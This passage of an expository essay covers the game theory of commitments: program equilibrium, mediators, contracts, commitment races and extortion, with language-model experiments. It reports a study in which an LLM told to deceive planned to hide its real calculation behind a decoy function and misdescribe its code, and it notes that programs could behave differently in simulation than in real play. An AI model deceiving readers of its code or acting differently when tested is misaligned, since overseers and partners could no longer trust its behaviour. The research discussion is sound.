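| Ann cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ann defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one the bank robbers faced. Each farmer does better by defecting no matter what the other does, so both defect and get 1 each.

A binding promise from Ann alone would not help. If she locks her pump at the low setting and shows Bob the lock, he can get 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, so he defects and she gets 0. If she locks it at the high setting, he also defects. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* that no such one-sided commitment leads to mutual cooperation in this game. The house buyer's bet worked because it changed the seller's best reply, but Bob's best reply is to defect whichever setting Ann locks in. Her commitment can change his choice only if it depends on what he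 does.

Suppose Ann can set her pump after seeing Bob's. She commits to cooperate if he does and to defect otherwise. Bob now gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so he cooperates. Once he has cooperated, Ann would gain 2 by defecting, so she needs a bond of at least 2, or a resolve that Bob can recognise.

If they have to set their pumps at the same time, each needs a commitment that depends on the other's commitment. "I'll cooperate if you do" is too vague, because if both say it, they keep their word whether they both cooperate or both defect.

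### The commitment folk theorem

Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet avoided this circularity in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). In their two-player games, each player picks a commitment device, which chooses its owner's act according to which device the other player picked. Such devices can produce any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach together, as long as neither gets less than the other could hold them to. For each such pair, the devices can be chosen so that neither player would gain by replacing their own. The commitments are voluntary, because either player can decline to use a device and play the original game.

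Bob can hold Ann to 1 by defecting, and she can always get at least 1 by defecting herself. The theorem therefore covers the outcome where both get 3. It also covers a deal in which Bob always cooperates and Ann cooperates only half the time, which gives her 4 on average and him 1.5. If her device defects against every device except the agreed one, Bob gets at most 1 by switching, so he does better by keeping the deal. Conditional commitments can therefore support lopsided deals and even extortion, as well as fair cooperation.

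The name comes from a similar result about repeated games, where players keep to a deal because cheating would leave them worse off later. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that conditional commitments can achieve the same range of outcomes when players meet only once.

The theorem assumes that the devices never fail and that each responds to the other player's actual device. Zhu and colleagues object that players may be unwilling or unable to reveal their commitments fully. As with the bank robbers, though, detection doesn't have to be perfect. If Ann's device detects a disguised defector with probability d, Bob gets 5 − 4d on average by cheating. This is less than the 3 he gets by cooperating if d is above one half, provided that her device never mistakes an honest partner for a cheat.

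### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz proposed in 2004 that the devices could be computer programs. Ann and Bob each install a program that reads the other program's source code and then sets the pump. Two programs are in program equilibrium if neither owner could do better by installing a different one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) add that company bylaws or a country's constitution could play the same role if the other side can inspect them.

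The simplest program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and otherwise defects. If both farmers install it, they get 3 each, and anyone who switches gets at most 1. The program avoids circularity because it compares two texts instead of predicting what the other program will do. But if Bob renames a single variable, both programs defect, even though the logic of his program hasn't changed. So the farmers have to agree on the exact text in advance.

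A more tolerant program searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one within a fixed length, and otherwise defects. When it meets its own copy, each seems to be waiting for the other, and one might expect both to defect. A result in mathematical logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement that the program cooperates with its copy.
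2. The code shows that if P has a proof, the program will find it and cooperate. So one can prove "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself.
4. P therefore has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate.

This is called Löbian cooperation. The argument above ignores the limit on proof length, but Critch and colleagues (2022) showed that the programs still cooperate if they can search through long enough proofs. Nobody can exploit such a program as long as its rules of proof are sound, because it cooperates only with programs that will cooperate with it. It also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting.

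A program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect can be exploited. Duclaux and colleagues solved the open problem of what happens when this program meets one that defects unless it can prove that the other will cooperate. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must do opposite things. The program that defects by default can't be exploited, so it defects and gets 5, while the other cooperates and gets 0.

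Proofs can also take too long to find. Some programs cooperate only because their own search for a proof has failed. To recognise such a partner, another program has to prove that the search failed, which may require a longer proof than it has time to find. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine whether some pairs of this kind cooperate, because the answer depends on an unsolved question about the length of proofs.

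### Copying a simulation

Caspar Oesterheld's program needs no proofs. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what the simulated program does.

If two such programs always simulated each other, they would never finish. But when the program meets its copy, each simulation may start another, and eventually one cooperates outright and every earlier one copies it. So both programs cooperate every time, after an average of 1/ε runs each. Their code can differ, and so can their values of ε.

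Suppose Ann installs this program, and Bob's program has a fixed chance q of cooperating each time it runs. Ann's program then cooperates with probability p = ε + (1 − ε)q, and Bob's average payoff is

3qp + 5(1 − q)p + (1 − q)(1 − p) = 1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)q − (1 − ε)q²

The slope of this payoff as q rises is

3 − 5ε − 2(1 − ε)q

The slope is smallest at q = 1, where it equals 1 − 3ε. If ε is at most 1/3, the slope is therefore never negative, and Bob does best by always cooperating, which earns him 3. With ε at 0.1, always defecting would earn him only 1.4. With ε at 1/2, he could earn 3.125 by cooperating half the time, which is better than always cooperating.

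A smaller ε also protects Ann better, since she gets 1 − ε against someone who always defects. But it requires more computing. An ε of 0.1 takes ten runs on average, and an ε of 0.01 takes a hundred.

The calculation assumes that Bob's program behaves the same in a simulation as at the well. If it could distinguish the two, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect at the well, and Bob would get 5.

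### How much the programs have to see

Suppose Ann's program can read only the first hundred lines of Bob's. Bob can make his program defect on line 101 without changing the part hers reads, so her program can't cooperate only when he leaves that line out. Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose each player can get any act they want by replacing their program with one that the other player can't distinguish from it. Then, as long as nobody picks a program at random, the programs can reach only outcomes that were already equilibria of the original game. In the farmers' game, the only such outcome is that both defect.

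Testing the other program has the same weakness. If Ann's program tests Bob's on a set of sample cases, Bob can write a program that behaves well on those cases and defects everywhere else. Tests deter him only if his program can't distinguish them from the real encounter.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs playing a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 to see how cooperation depends on transparency. Programs that earned more than average became more common. When the programs could read each other completely, every population ended in full cooperation. In any fully cooperative equilibrium among the eight, both players choose the suspicious proof-searching program at least one time in nine. When the programs were less transparent, they generally cooperated less.

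The researchers chose which programs to include, and in a larger library of ten, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. Two of the pairings among the original eight also depend on the unsolved question about proofs. If the researchers assumed the wrong answer, the figure for the eight programs falls from 100 to 95.9 per cent.

### Language models that write the programs

Until recently, people had to write such programs themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could write and read them. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner who always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and any revealing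 class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies that involve chance. If models caught disguised defectors this often, they would easily beat the one half that Ann's device needs, but the test doesn't show that they would, because nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader.

In the main experiment, the model Kimi-K2 wrote Python programs for both sides of a prisoner's dilemma with the farmers' payoffs. Each pair of programs played ten moves. Then both sides rewrote their programs, and they continued like this for ten rounds. Before writing, each side could see the program its opponent had used in the previous round. The programs could also read each other's current code while playing. The researchers gave each side one of three instructions:

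- maximise its own score,
- maximise its score as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent,
- maximise its score, using deception where that helps.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times. All three types generally scored highest against cooperative opponents. The other two types exploited cooperative players only moderately, and deceptive players did not do much better than the opponents they tried to deceive. When the researchers simulated competition among the types over many generations, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable.

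In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, purely self-interested players came to dominate. One deceptive player planned to hide its real calculation behind a decoy function and describe the code as a slight improvement on a simple rule. Its finished program included the calculation but not the decoy.

These results provide less evidence about program equilibrium than the setting suggests. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players moved towards simple rules such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Tit-for-tat works because the players meet repeatedly, so it doesn't require reading any code. The players still responded to their opponents, but mostly by rewriting their own programs between rounds.

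In a smaller test that came closer to the theory, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with similar programs, even if the code was not identical. Over ten runs of twenty moves, the programs cooperated 85.5 per cent of the time. After a move on which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. So programs written separately can cooperate without being exact copies, at least when the models writing them have the same instructions. But the researchers had told the models to write such programs and suggested that the programs start by cooperating, so the test doesn't show that a self-interested model would choose this design.

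Lin and colleagues also had a language model write programs in response to another player's code, but only for tasks in which both players wanted the same result. Neither player could gain by cheating, so they needed to coordinate but not to commit. A better test of program equilibrium would use a single move, new opponents each time and no instruction to cooperate. Each program would then have to respond to code its author had never seen, and it could not punish cheating on a later move.

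### Mediators and contracts

When current language models play a game only once and have no way to commit, they behave much as theory predicts for selfish players. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in four games where everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted to defect. Under these conditions, all six defected throughout. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms: repetition with the same partner, repetition with changing partners whose records the players could see, a mediator, or a contract.

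A neighbour could act as a mediator for the farmers. Each farmer can hand her control of their pump, and she has announced that she will cooperate for both if both hand over control. If only one does, she will defect for that farmer. If Bob hands over control, Ann gets 3 by doing the same and at most 1 by keeping control. If Bob keeps control, Ann does as well by handing hers over as by defecting herself. So Ann never does worse by using the mediator than by keeping control.

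A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose Ann and Bob agree that whoever defects will pay the other 2.5. Defecting against a cooperator now brings 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector brings 0 + 2.5 = 2.5, more than the 1 that each gets if both defect and their payments cancel out. Each farmer therefore does best by cooperating, whatever the other does.

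Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four additions allow self-interested players to reach better outcomes in equilibrium. In their experiments, however, contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation from repeated play fell sharply when partners changed. Contracts and mediators plausibly worked better because players need little faith in each other's reasoning to use them. Under the contract above, Ann should cooperate even if she thinks Bob reasons badly. If she relies on reputation instead, her strategy works only if later partners interpret her record correctly.

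### Learning when to commit

A contract like the farmers' requires someone to write it. Zhu and colleagues studied programs that learn to make their own agreements by trial and error. Their game has three stages:

1. Each agent proposes an act for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
3. If everyone has committed, they carry out the plan. Otherwise, everyone chooses freely.

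Suppose Ann and Bob both propose to cooperate. If both commit, they get 3 each. If either declines, they play the original game and get 1 each. Ann can't gain by proposing to defect, because Bob would refuse to commit to that plan. Zhu and colleagues prove that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and that it is better for both players than any other. The players only have to see each other's proposals; they don't have to reveal how they make decisions, as they would if they used programs that read each other.

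Mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If Bob always declines, Ann can't get more than 1. The agents therefore have to learn to use the option. Zhu and colleagues propose a training method in which each agent considers how its proposal affects the others' willingness to commit, and how that affects its own reward. They report that agents trained this way learned faster and earned more than several alternatives, including agents that learned independently and agents with contracts or mediators.

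However, the agents learn only which agreements are worth making. They do not learn to keep them, because the game carries out the plan automatically once everyone has committed. Outside a simulation, someone would have to build a mechanism to enforce the agreements.

### When the parties can't agree on an outcome

The farmers have an obvious deal to sign, but the countries disputing the seaway opened by melting ice may not. In the version that Sauerberg and Oesterheld analyse, each country chooses whether to claim all of the seaway or only the disputed part, and whether to send its navy or just announce the claim.

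If one country claims everything and the other claims only a part, the first provokes international outrage and gets −10, while the other gets 10. Whatever the other country does, announcing a partial claim is better for a country than claiming everything, whether by announcement or by sending its navy. So both will claim only the disputed part, which leaves them in a game of chicken. If both announce their claims, they share control and get 2 each. If only one sends its navy, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both send their navies, they fight and get −10 each.

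Suppose each country expects to be the one that gets 5. No single plan can give both countries 5, because no outcome is worth more than 7 in total. The highest total comes when both countries claim everything, one with its navy and the other by announcement, for payoffs of 8 and −1.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose that the countries settle the matter with a token game. Each country secretly writes "navy" or "announcement", and they reveal their choices at the same time. They have already committed to carry out a plan for each result, using a random draw that neither can rig.

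| What they write | Original payoffs | Token payoffs | What they then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both "announcement" | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | Both announce partial claims (20%), or both claim everything with one navy (40% for each country's navy) |
| First "navy", second "announcement" | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | Both claim everything, with the first country's navy (2/3) or the second's (1/3) |
| First "announcement", second "navy" | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same, with the chances reversed |
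| Both "navy" | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | Both announce partial claims (1/2) or both send navies to the disputed part (1/2) |

In the second row, for example, the second country gets 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 8 = 2 on average.

Each payoff v in the original game becomes 0.6v + 2 in the token game. The 2025 workshop version of the paper lists the worst result as −5.5, but the formula gives 0.6 × (−10) + 2 = −4, and the even draw in the last row also gives −4.

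The correction matters because the proposal relies on the countries playing both games in the same way. In the original game, a country should send its navy if the chance that the other will do so is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent. With −4 in the token game, the threshold for writing "navy" is also 3/13. With −5.5 it would be about 19 per cent, so a country might write "announcement" when it would have sent its navy in the original game.

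If the countries do play both games the same way, the token version leaves neither worse off on average and at least one better off, whatever would have happened in the original game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld call such a change a safe Pareto improvement. The countries don't have to predict or agree on who would have won the original dispute.

Leaders might play the token game differently from the real one. Its worst result is less terrible, so a leader might write "navy" more readily than he would send real ships. If the payoffs measure everything he cares about, he has no reason to do so, because the other payoffs have shrunk in the same proportion. But real leaders may still be bolder on paper.

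The improvement is also safe only on average. Suppose the second country would have got 0 in the original game. In the token game it expects 2, but two times in three the draw leaves it with −1. It can then get 10 by claiming only the disputed part, a gain of 11. This is the largest temptation in the scheme, so a bond of 11 is enough if detection is certain, but otherwise it must be larger. Outsiders can watch the claims and the ships, so they don't need to know how either government decides.

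Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider simpler agreements, in which each side gives up certain acts in advance, as in disarmament. These agreements are easy to monitor but can be very hard to find in large games. Deciding whether a game has one that is sure to leave nobody worse off is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Which schemes can run on weak commitments

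Ann and Bob could keep their signed agreement through resolve alone. Each would gain 2 by cheating, but keeping the agreement passes Gauthier's test because each gets 3 from it and would have got 1 without it. However, each would have to know that the other has this resolve. A bond of 2 would remove the need for that knowledge by cancelling the gain from cheating.

Gauthier's kind of resolve may fail in the seaway dispute. After an unlucky draw, the second country has −1, but it would have had 0 if it had never joined the scheme. Keeping its commitment therefore fails Gauthier's test, and the country may break its word. A country that follows the best policy would accept the loss, because it judges the scheme as it looked before the draw. If the two governments can't tell which kind of agent they are dealing with, they need strong commitments.

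Mediation is binding because someone who has handed over the pump has no decision left to make. Program equilibrium is usually binding too, because the owners can't intervene once the programs have read each other. If Bob could override his pump at that point, he would gain 2 by doing so, and Ann would learn nothing useful from his code. Company bylaws have the same weakness if the board can change them the same evening.

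The programs can also represent how the agents themselves decide. If Ann and Bob are constrained maximisers in Gauthier's sense, and each can see that the other is one, they both cooperate although nothing stops either from defecting. Their commitments are weak but reliable. Those who think only binding commitments count would still say that Bob has no reason to cooperate if he can reconsider after Ann has seen what kind of agent he is.

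## What commitments can do for threats

When Ann commits to cooperate only if Bob does, she makes both a promise and a threat. The threat is mild, because carrying it out only leaves Bob where he would have been without a deal. But an agent that can make its actions depend on someone else's can also threaten to leave that person worse off than that unless they meet a demand. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) notes that conditional commitments can support precise threats as well as precise promises.

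### Why a threat is harder to keep

John the blackmailer wants $1,000 from Patrick, who would lose $5,000 if John exposed him. Suppose exposing Patrick would cost John $500, because the police might trace him. If Patrick refuses to pay, John is better off dropping the matter, so Patrick will refuse if he knows this. A bond of $500 would make the threat strong.

The hitchhiker pays $1,000 to keep his promise, but making it saved his life. John would have to spend $500 to carry out his threat after it had already failed, and would get nothing for it. He therefore lacks much of what makes people keep weak promises. His threat fails Gauthier's test, as the store's did. Guilt helps people keep promises, but John would probably feel guiltier about exposing Patrick than about letting him off.

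But an agent doesn't have to carry out a threat that works. If enough targets pay, an agent that follows the policy that was best given its starting beliefs might therefore carry out a threat that has failed, just as an updateless store might go through with its price war. Patrick may reason the same way and adopt a policy of refusing every blackmailer. If neither agent abandons his policy, John exposes Patrick and both lose.

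### Chicken

The simplest model of this clash is Chicken, the game Alice played against an oncoming driver. The payoffs here are the same as in the seaway dispute.

| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| First driver goes straight | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) retells a standard story in which one driver in a game of chicken detaches his steering wheel and throws it out of the car where the other driver can see. She can now get 0 by yielding or −10 by going straight, so she yields and he gets 5. A bond of 10 that he forfeits if he swerves would also work, because swerving would save him only 10 if she kept going. A vow that nothing enforces works only if she believes that he would rather crash than break it.

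The first visible strong commitment therefore wins. If both drivers can commit but neither can see whether the other has, the game has an equilibrium in which each commits with some probability p. A driver is willing to leave this to chance only if both choices are worth the same:

2(1 − p) = 5(1 − p) − 10p

This gives p = 3/13, the same threshold as for sending a navy in the seaway dispute. Both drivers commit, and crash, in 9 games out of 169, or about 5 per cent. Each averages 20/13 ≈ 1.54, less than the 2 each would get if neither could commit.

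### The commitment race

The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) credits Daniel Kokotajlo with the term "commitment race". His 2019 argument is about agents that choose acts solely by their expected consequences and don't care how their situation came about. He calls these agents consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than philosophers usually do.

Such agents will threaten anyone who is likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless enough of their reputation is at stake. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can dictate terms to the other, so each wants to commit as soon as possible.

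An agent can commit later than another and still effectively come first. If Ann works out today what Bob will commit to next week, she has to choose today with his commitment in mind, so her own reasoning has put her behind him. Each agent would like to learn more before committing, and they would all be better off if they all did so, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest. They therefore commit while they still know too little to do it well.

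In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to resist bullies and punish them heavily. One regards any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both respectable standards. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get. Suppose systems A and B are dividing 100 units of land, and B can use at most 50. The Nash solution gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 67 and B about 33, which is two thirds of each one's maximum. If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, they claim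 about 117 units in total, and each sees the other's claim as bullying. If each had committed to the other's standard instead, they would have claimed about 83 units in total, and both claims could have been met.

Kokotajlo argues that AI systems might fight over such things even if people seldom do. An AI system may be able to make a devastating, lifelong commitment just by altering its code, and may find it easier to prove that it has done so. It may also be harder to retaliate against and care less about its reputation. A critic of his argument thought that an agent able to bind itself absolutely would be far more hesitant to do so, because it would give up so much flexibility. Kokotajlo accepts that each agent weighs this loss, but argues that the competition still pushes it to commit sooner than would be best for everyone.

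### Refusing unfair demands at random

Yudkowsky replied that only agents that act like idiots when faced with a commitment would get into such a race. Suppose two people can split $10 if they agree on how, and get nothing otherwise. One has committed to taking at least $6. A coward would accept the remaining $4. Yudkowsky, who thinks $5 each is fair, would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6. The other person would then average slightly less than $6 × 5/6 = $5, and would have done better to ask for $5.

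The same rule covers larger demands. Someone who demands x dollars gets agreement with a probability just under 5/x.

| Demand | Chance of agreement | Demander's average | Responder's average | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1 | $5.00 | $5.00 | $0 |
| $6 | 5/6 | $5.00 | $3.33 | $1.67 |
| $8 | 5/8 | $5.00 | $1.25 | $3.75 |
| $9 | 5/9 | $5.00 | $0.56 | $4.44 |

A responder who always gave in to a $6 demand would get $4. Refusing at random costs the responder $0.67 of that on average, and the cost peaks at about $0.86 for a demand near $7. In return, nobody has a reason to demand more than $5.

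The rule is also less severe than a vow never to accept an unfair offer, which would leave both sides with nothing whenever they disagreed even slightly about what was fair. In the land dispute, B could accept A's demand for 67 units with a probability of just under three quarters. The chance of war would then be about one in four, whereas the vow would make war certain.

When disagreement is worse than getting nothing, refusal costs more. In Chicken, a driver facing someone who has thrown out the wheel would have to yield with a probability y such that

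5y − 10(1 − y) ≤ 2

if 2 is the fair share. She can therefore yield at most 80 per cent of the time, and the remaining crashes cost her an average of 2. Suppose that a share k of drivers would throw out the wheel whatever her policy was, and the rest would yield if it didn't pay. Her policy then earns her 2(1 − k) − 2k, compared with 0 for always yielding, so it is worth having if k is below one half.

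Refusing at random is itself a commitment, because one time in six the responder has to turn down $4 and get nothing in exchange. Someone who thinks only binding commitments count would take the money then, unless he had bound himself to obey the random draw. The demander also has to believe, before making the demand, that the responder will follow this policy.

The rule also needs a shared idea of fairness. Two people who each think they deserve $7 each treat the other's fair share as $3. If one demands $7, the other agrees with probability just under 3/7, so they usually end up with nothing. And if a self-serving standard of fairness wins a larger share, agents have a reason to settle on one early, which restarts the race. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, a post on LessWrong, finds no convincing argument that most superintelligent agents would converge on compatible notions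 of fairness.

Dai was less sure than Yudkowsky that commitment races have a good solution, even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem since 2009 without much progress, and others had also got stuck. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai didn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even informally. He thought it just as plausible that everyone would try to win the races as cleverly as possible, perhaps with some trading. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic problem he could not resolve. He had meant only to describe properties that a solution would need.

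Kokotajlo answered that someone who refuses at random is not a consequentialist in his sense, because accepting has better consequences once the demand has been made. He expects agents that deserve to be called rational to handle these situations well, but he worries that people will build AI systems that don't. Designers may copy the textbook rule of making the best response to whatever others do, or a system may pick up that rule early because it works well in most settings. By the time the system could adopt a better rule, it might already be in a commitment race.

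He later added, as a reason for optimism, that bullying is worthwhile only if there are enough cowards. With the payoffs above, more than four out of five opponents must give way for a driver who throws out the wheel to do better than one who settles for 2 each time.

### Commitments to ignore commitments

Patrick can try to protect himself by publicly committing to refuse all blackmail. But John can commit to exposing anyone who doesn't pay, including people who have made such a commitment. Patrick can then commit to refusing even blackmailers of this kind, but John can match that too, and each can keep matching whatever clause the other adds.

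Whether one side's action still responds to the other's matters more than the extra clauses. A fixed policy of refusing protects Patrick if John threatens only people who would pay, but if John threatens everyone regardless, Patrick does better to pay. If each waits to see what the other would do, they can wait forever, like two programs that always simulate each other. In practice they have to stop somewhere and act on a guess.

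The victim and the blackmailer can make commitments of the same form, "I will refuse whatever you do" and "I will threaten whatever you do", so logic alone does not favour the victim. But if both are stubborn, Patrick, the victim, loses $5,000, while John, the blackmailer, loses only $500. Always refusing is better for Patrick than always paying $1,000 if fewer than one in five blackmailers would persist against him, because his expected loss from refusing is then less than $5,000 × 1/5 = $1,000.

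An agent can also avoid learning about the other's commitments. A blindfolded driver can't see that the other driver has thrown out his steering wheel, so throwing it out doesn't influence her. If both wear blindfolds, each is again making commitments that the other can't see. Kokotajlo responds that putting on a blindfold is much like making a commitment, because the driver has decided to act on what she already believes and hopes the other will adjust. If each driver relies on the other to see, they may crash.

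*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, at first argued similarly that an agent could resist influence by committing before it simulated the other agent. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that if both sides race, the proposed scheme might keep a slight overlap in their demands from becoming a disaster.

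### Extortion when the order is fixed

In *Commitment and Extortion*, Harrenstein, Brandt and Fischer (2007) avoid the regress by assuming that players commit in a fixed order and cannot break their commitments. Each player can make her act depend on the acts of those who commit after her. They call a set of commitments an extortion if each player's commitment is the best she can make, given the commitments already in place. They illustrate the power of a conditional threat with this game, in which the row player's payoff is listed first.

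| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so without commitments the row player chooses Top and each gets 2. Now suppose the column player first commits to playing Right after Top and Left after Bottom. The row player would then get 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom, so the row player chooses Bottom and the column player gets 3. An unconditional commitment could not achieve this. The threat needs a bond of 2, because the column player would gain 2 by playing Left instead of Right after Top.

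They prove that with two players and conditional commitments, it never hurts to commit first. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who has to announce a move first loses, but wins if allowed to announce a response to every move instead. With three players, going first can be a mistake. In one of their games, two players want exactly the same things, but only one of them is well placed to threaten the third. The two players get a payoff of 2 each if the well-placed one commits first and the other commits last, but only 1 each if the badly placed one goes first.

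Another of their results bears on the waste in commitment races. If everyone would prefer some other outcome to the one an extortion produces, the extorter could have obtained that outcome by keeping the same threats and promising something better. So the extorter never needs an extortion that harms everyone, and always has one available that wastes nothing. In the example above, the row player loses 1 and the column player gains 1. Crashes and wars come from things the model leaves out, such as commitments that other players don't see or threats that fail.

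In *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?*, Landis and Schwartzbach (2023) let commitments depend on other commitments as well as on acts. They have in mind smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that anyone can read and nobody can stop. In their simplest example, one agent owns a coin and chooses whether to hand it over to a second agent, who then chooses whether to trigger nuclear annihilation. Normally the owner keeps the coin, because the second agent's threat to retaliate is empty. If the second agent can first install a program that triggers annihilation automatically when the coin is withheld, the owner hands it over.

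In a second example, one side commits to punishing the other for making a commitment. Each new British prime minister writes secret letters telling submarine commanders what to do if a nuclear strike has destroyed the government. Landis and Schwartzbach imagine that an enemy can read the letters and has already ordered its own submarines to attack if the letters contain an order to retaliate. The prime minister can then order retaliation, which would bring on an attack, or forbid it, which would leave the country defenceless. If Britain had committed first, it could have threatened to attack any enemy that gave its submarines such an order.

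They call a game Stackelberg resilient if adding such commitments, in any order, leaves its equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Chicken is not resilient, because whoever commits first gets 5. To show that resilience can depend on small details, they compare two published escrow schemes, in which a program holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive.

In one scheme, both sides pay a deposit, and a buyer who wrongly disputes a delivery loses his deposit. Suppose the item is worth $100 to the buyer, its price is $60 and his deposit is $20. The seller can commit to sending the wrong item unless the buyer commits to disputing the right one. The buyer complies because he is still 100 − 60 − 20 = $20 better off after losing the deposit. The seller makes no extra money from this, so only a seller with some malice would do it. The other scheme is resilient because it sends disputes to an arbiter who sometimes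 makes mistakes, so a seller who provokes a false dispute might lose it.

Third parties can sometimes defuse a threat with a counter-threat, but Landis and Schwartzbach show that this depends on timing. Someone who commits last cannot undo a threat that already works, because by then the target has had to decide whether to comply. Designers can't always check for such weaknesses in advance. Deciding whether a game is resilient is easy when the game has two players who see every move, but so hard in general that no known method is fast in every case.

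### Incompatible demands

Most negotiations have no fixed order of moves, and both sides can commit before either knows what the other has done. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, studied two bargainers who announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each may back down at a cost that only that bargainer knows. According to the summary in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (Dutta 2011), disagreement can occur, and every equilibrium carries some risk of it if high costs of backing down are unlikely. A bargainer who thinks the other can probably back down has more reason to risk disagreement.

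In Ellingsen and Miettinen's 2008 model, each side's attempt to commit succeeds with probability q, which is below 1, and reduces that side's payoff only slightly. Repeatedly ruling out strategies that are always worse than some alternative leaves only one outcome, in which both sides try to commit and end in conflict with probability q².

A simplified version shows why both sides try to commit. Two people divide 100. If neither is bound, they get 50 each. If only one is bound, she gets everything, and if both are bound, they get nothing. Suppose each attempt to commit succeeds with probability q = 1/2. If the other person doesn't try, trying yields 75 on average rather than 50. If the other person does try, trying yields 37.5 rather than 25. So both try, and each averages 37.5 instead of the 50 they would get if neither tried, as in a prisoner's dilemma.

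Stronger commitments do more damage in this example. If an attempt to commit works one time in ten, conflict has a probability of 1 per cent and each person averages 49.5. If it works nine times in ten, the figures are 81 per cent and 9.5. This is some evidence that weak commitments make bargaining safer. Tatur also finds that, as both sides' power to commit approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash bargaining solution.

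But the relationship doesn't always hold. In Miettinen and Vanberg's model of bargaining over many rounds, a group that needs unanimity can avoid delay only if it is small and its members' commitments are likely enough to bind. According to the theoretical work that Chlaß and Miettinen review, commitments usually affect only who gets what if everyone knows what the others would lose by backing down.

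In one version of Chlaß and Miettinen's own experiment, both people could commit at the same time to a minimum share of the 12 euros. Committing could only hurt the proposer, because she could instead wait and offer whatever the responder had committed to. Many proposers committed anyway. Both sides mostly chose an even split, so their demands were compatible, and in late rounds they wasted almost none of the money.

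This supports Yudkowsky's view that a shared idea of fairness can stop a race. But few standards of fairness are as obvious as an even split of 12 euros. The experiment does not show what would happen if two reasonable standards conflicted, as in the land dispute.

### Commitments by AI systems

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls credible commitment "dual-use" because the devices that make promises believable can also make threats believable. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, would be a more effective form of extortion if the criminals could credibly promise to unlock the files once paid. States with AI-controlled weapons could credibly tie threats to much more complicated demands than anyone can today.

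An automatic threat can also be carried out by mistake. The survey's example is the Soviet system Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch even if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It made retaliation credible but left little chance to stop a launch after a false alarm. Giving a person the power to intervene does not always prevent such mistakes. In 2003, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. A threat may also be credible only to the extent that nobody can intervene, which gives governments a reason to automate the decision.

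The survey recommends deciding which kinds of commitments AI systems may make and where, and keeping people involved when the stakes are high. It also suggests identifying individual AI agents so that they can build reputations. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear the losses from each one and escape punishment afterwards. Reputation should therefore help people who make promises more than people who make threats. Courts already favour promises over threats, since they would enforce the hitchhiker's contract with the driver but not a bet by John that he will expose Patrick.

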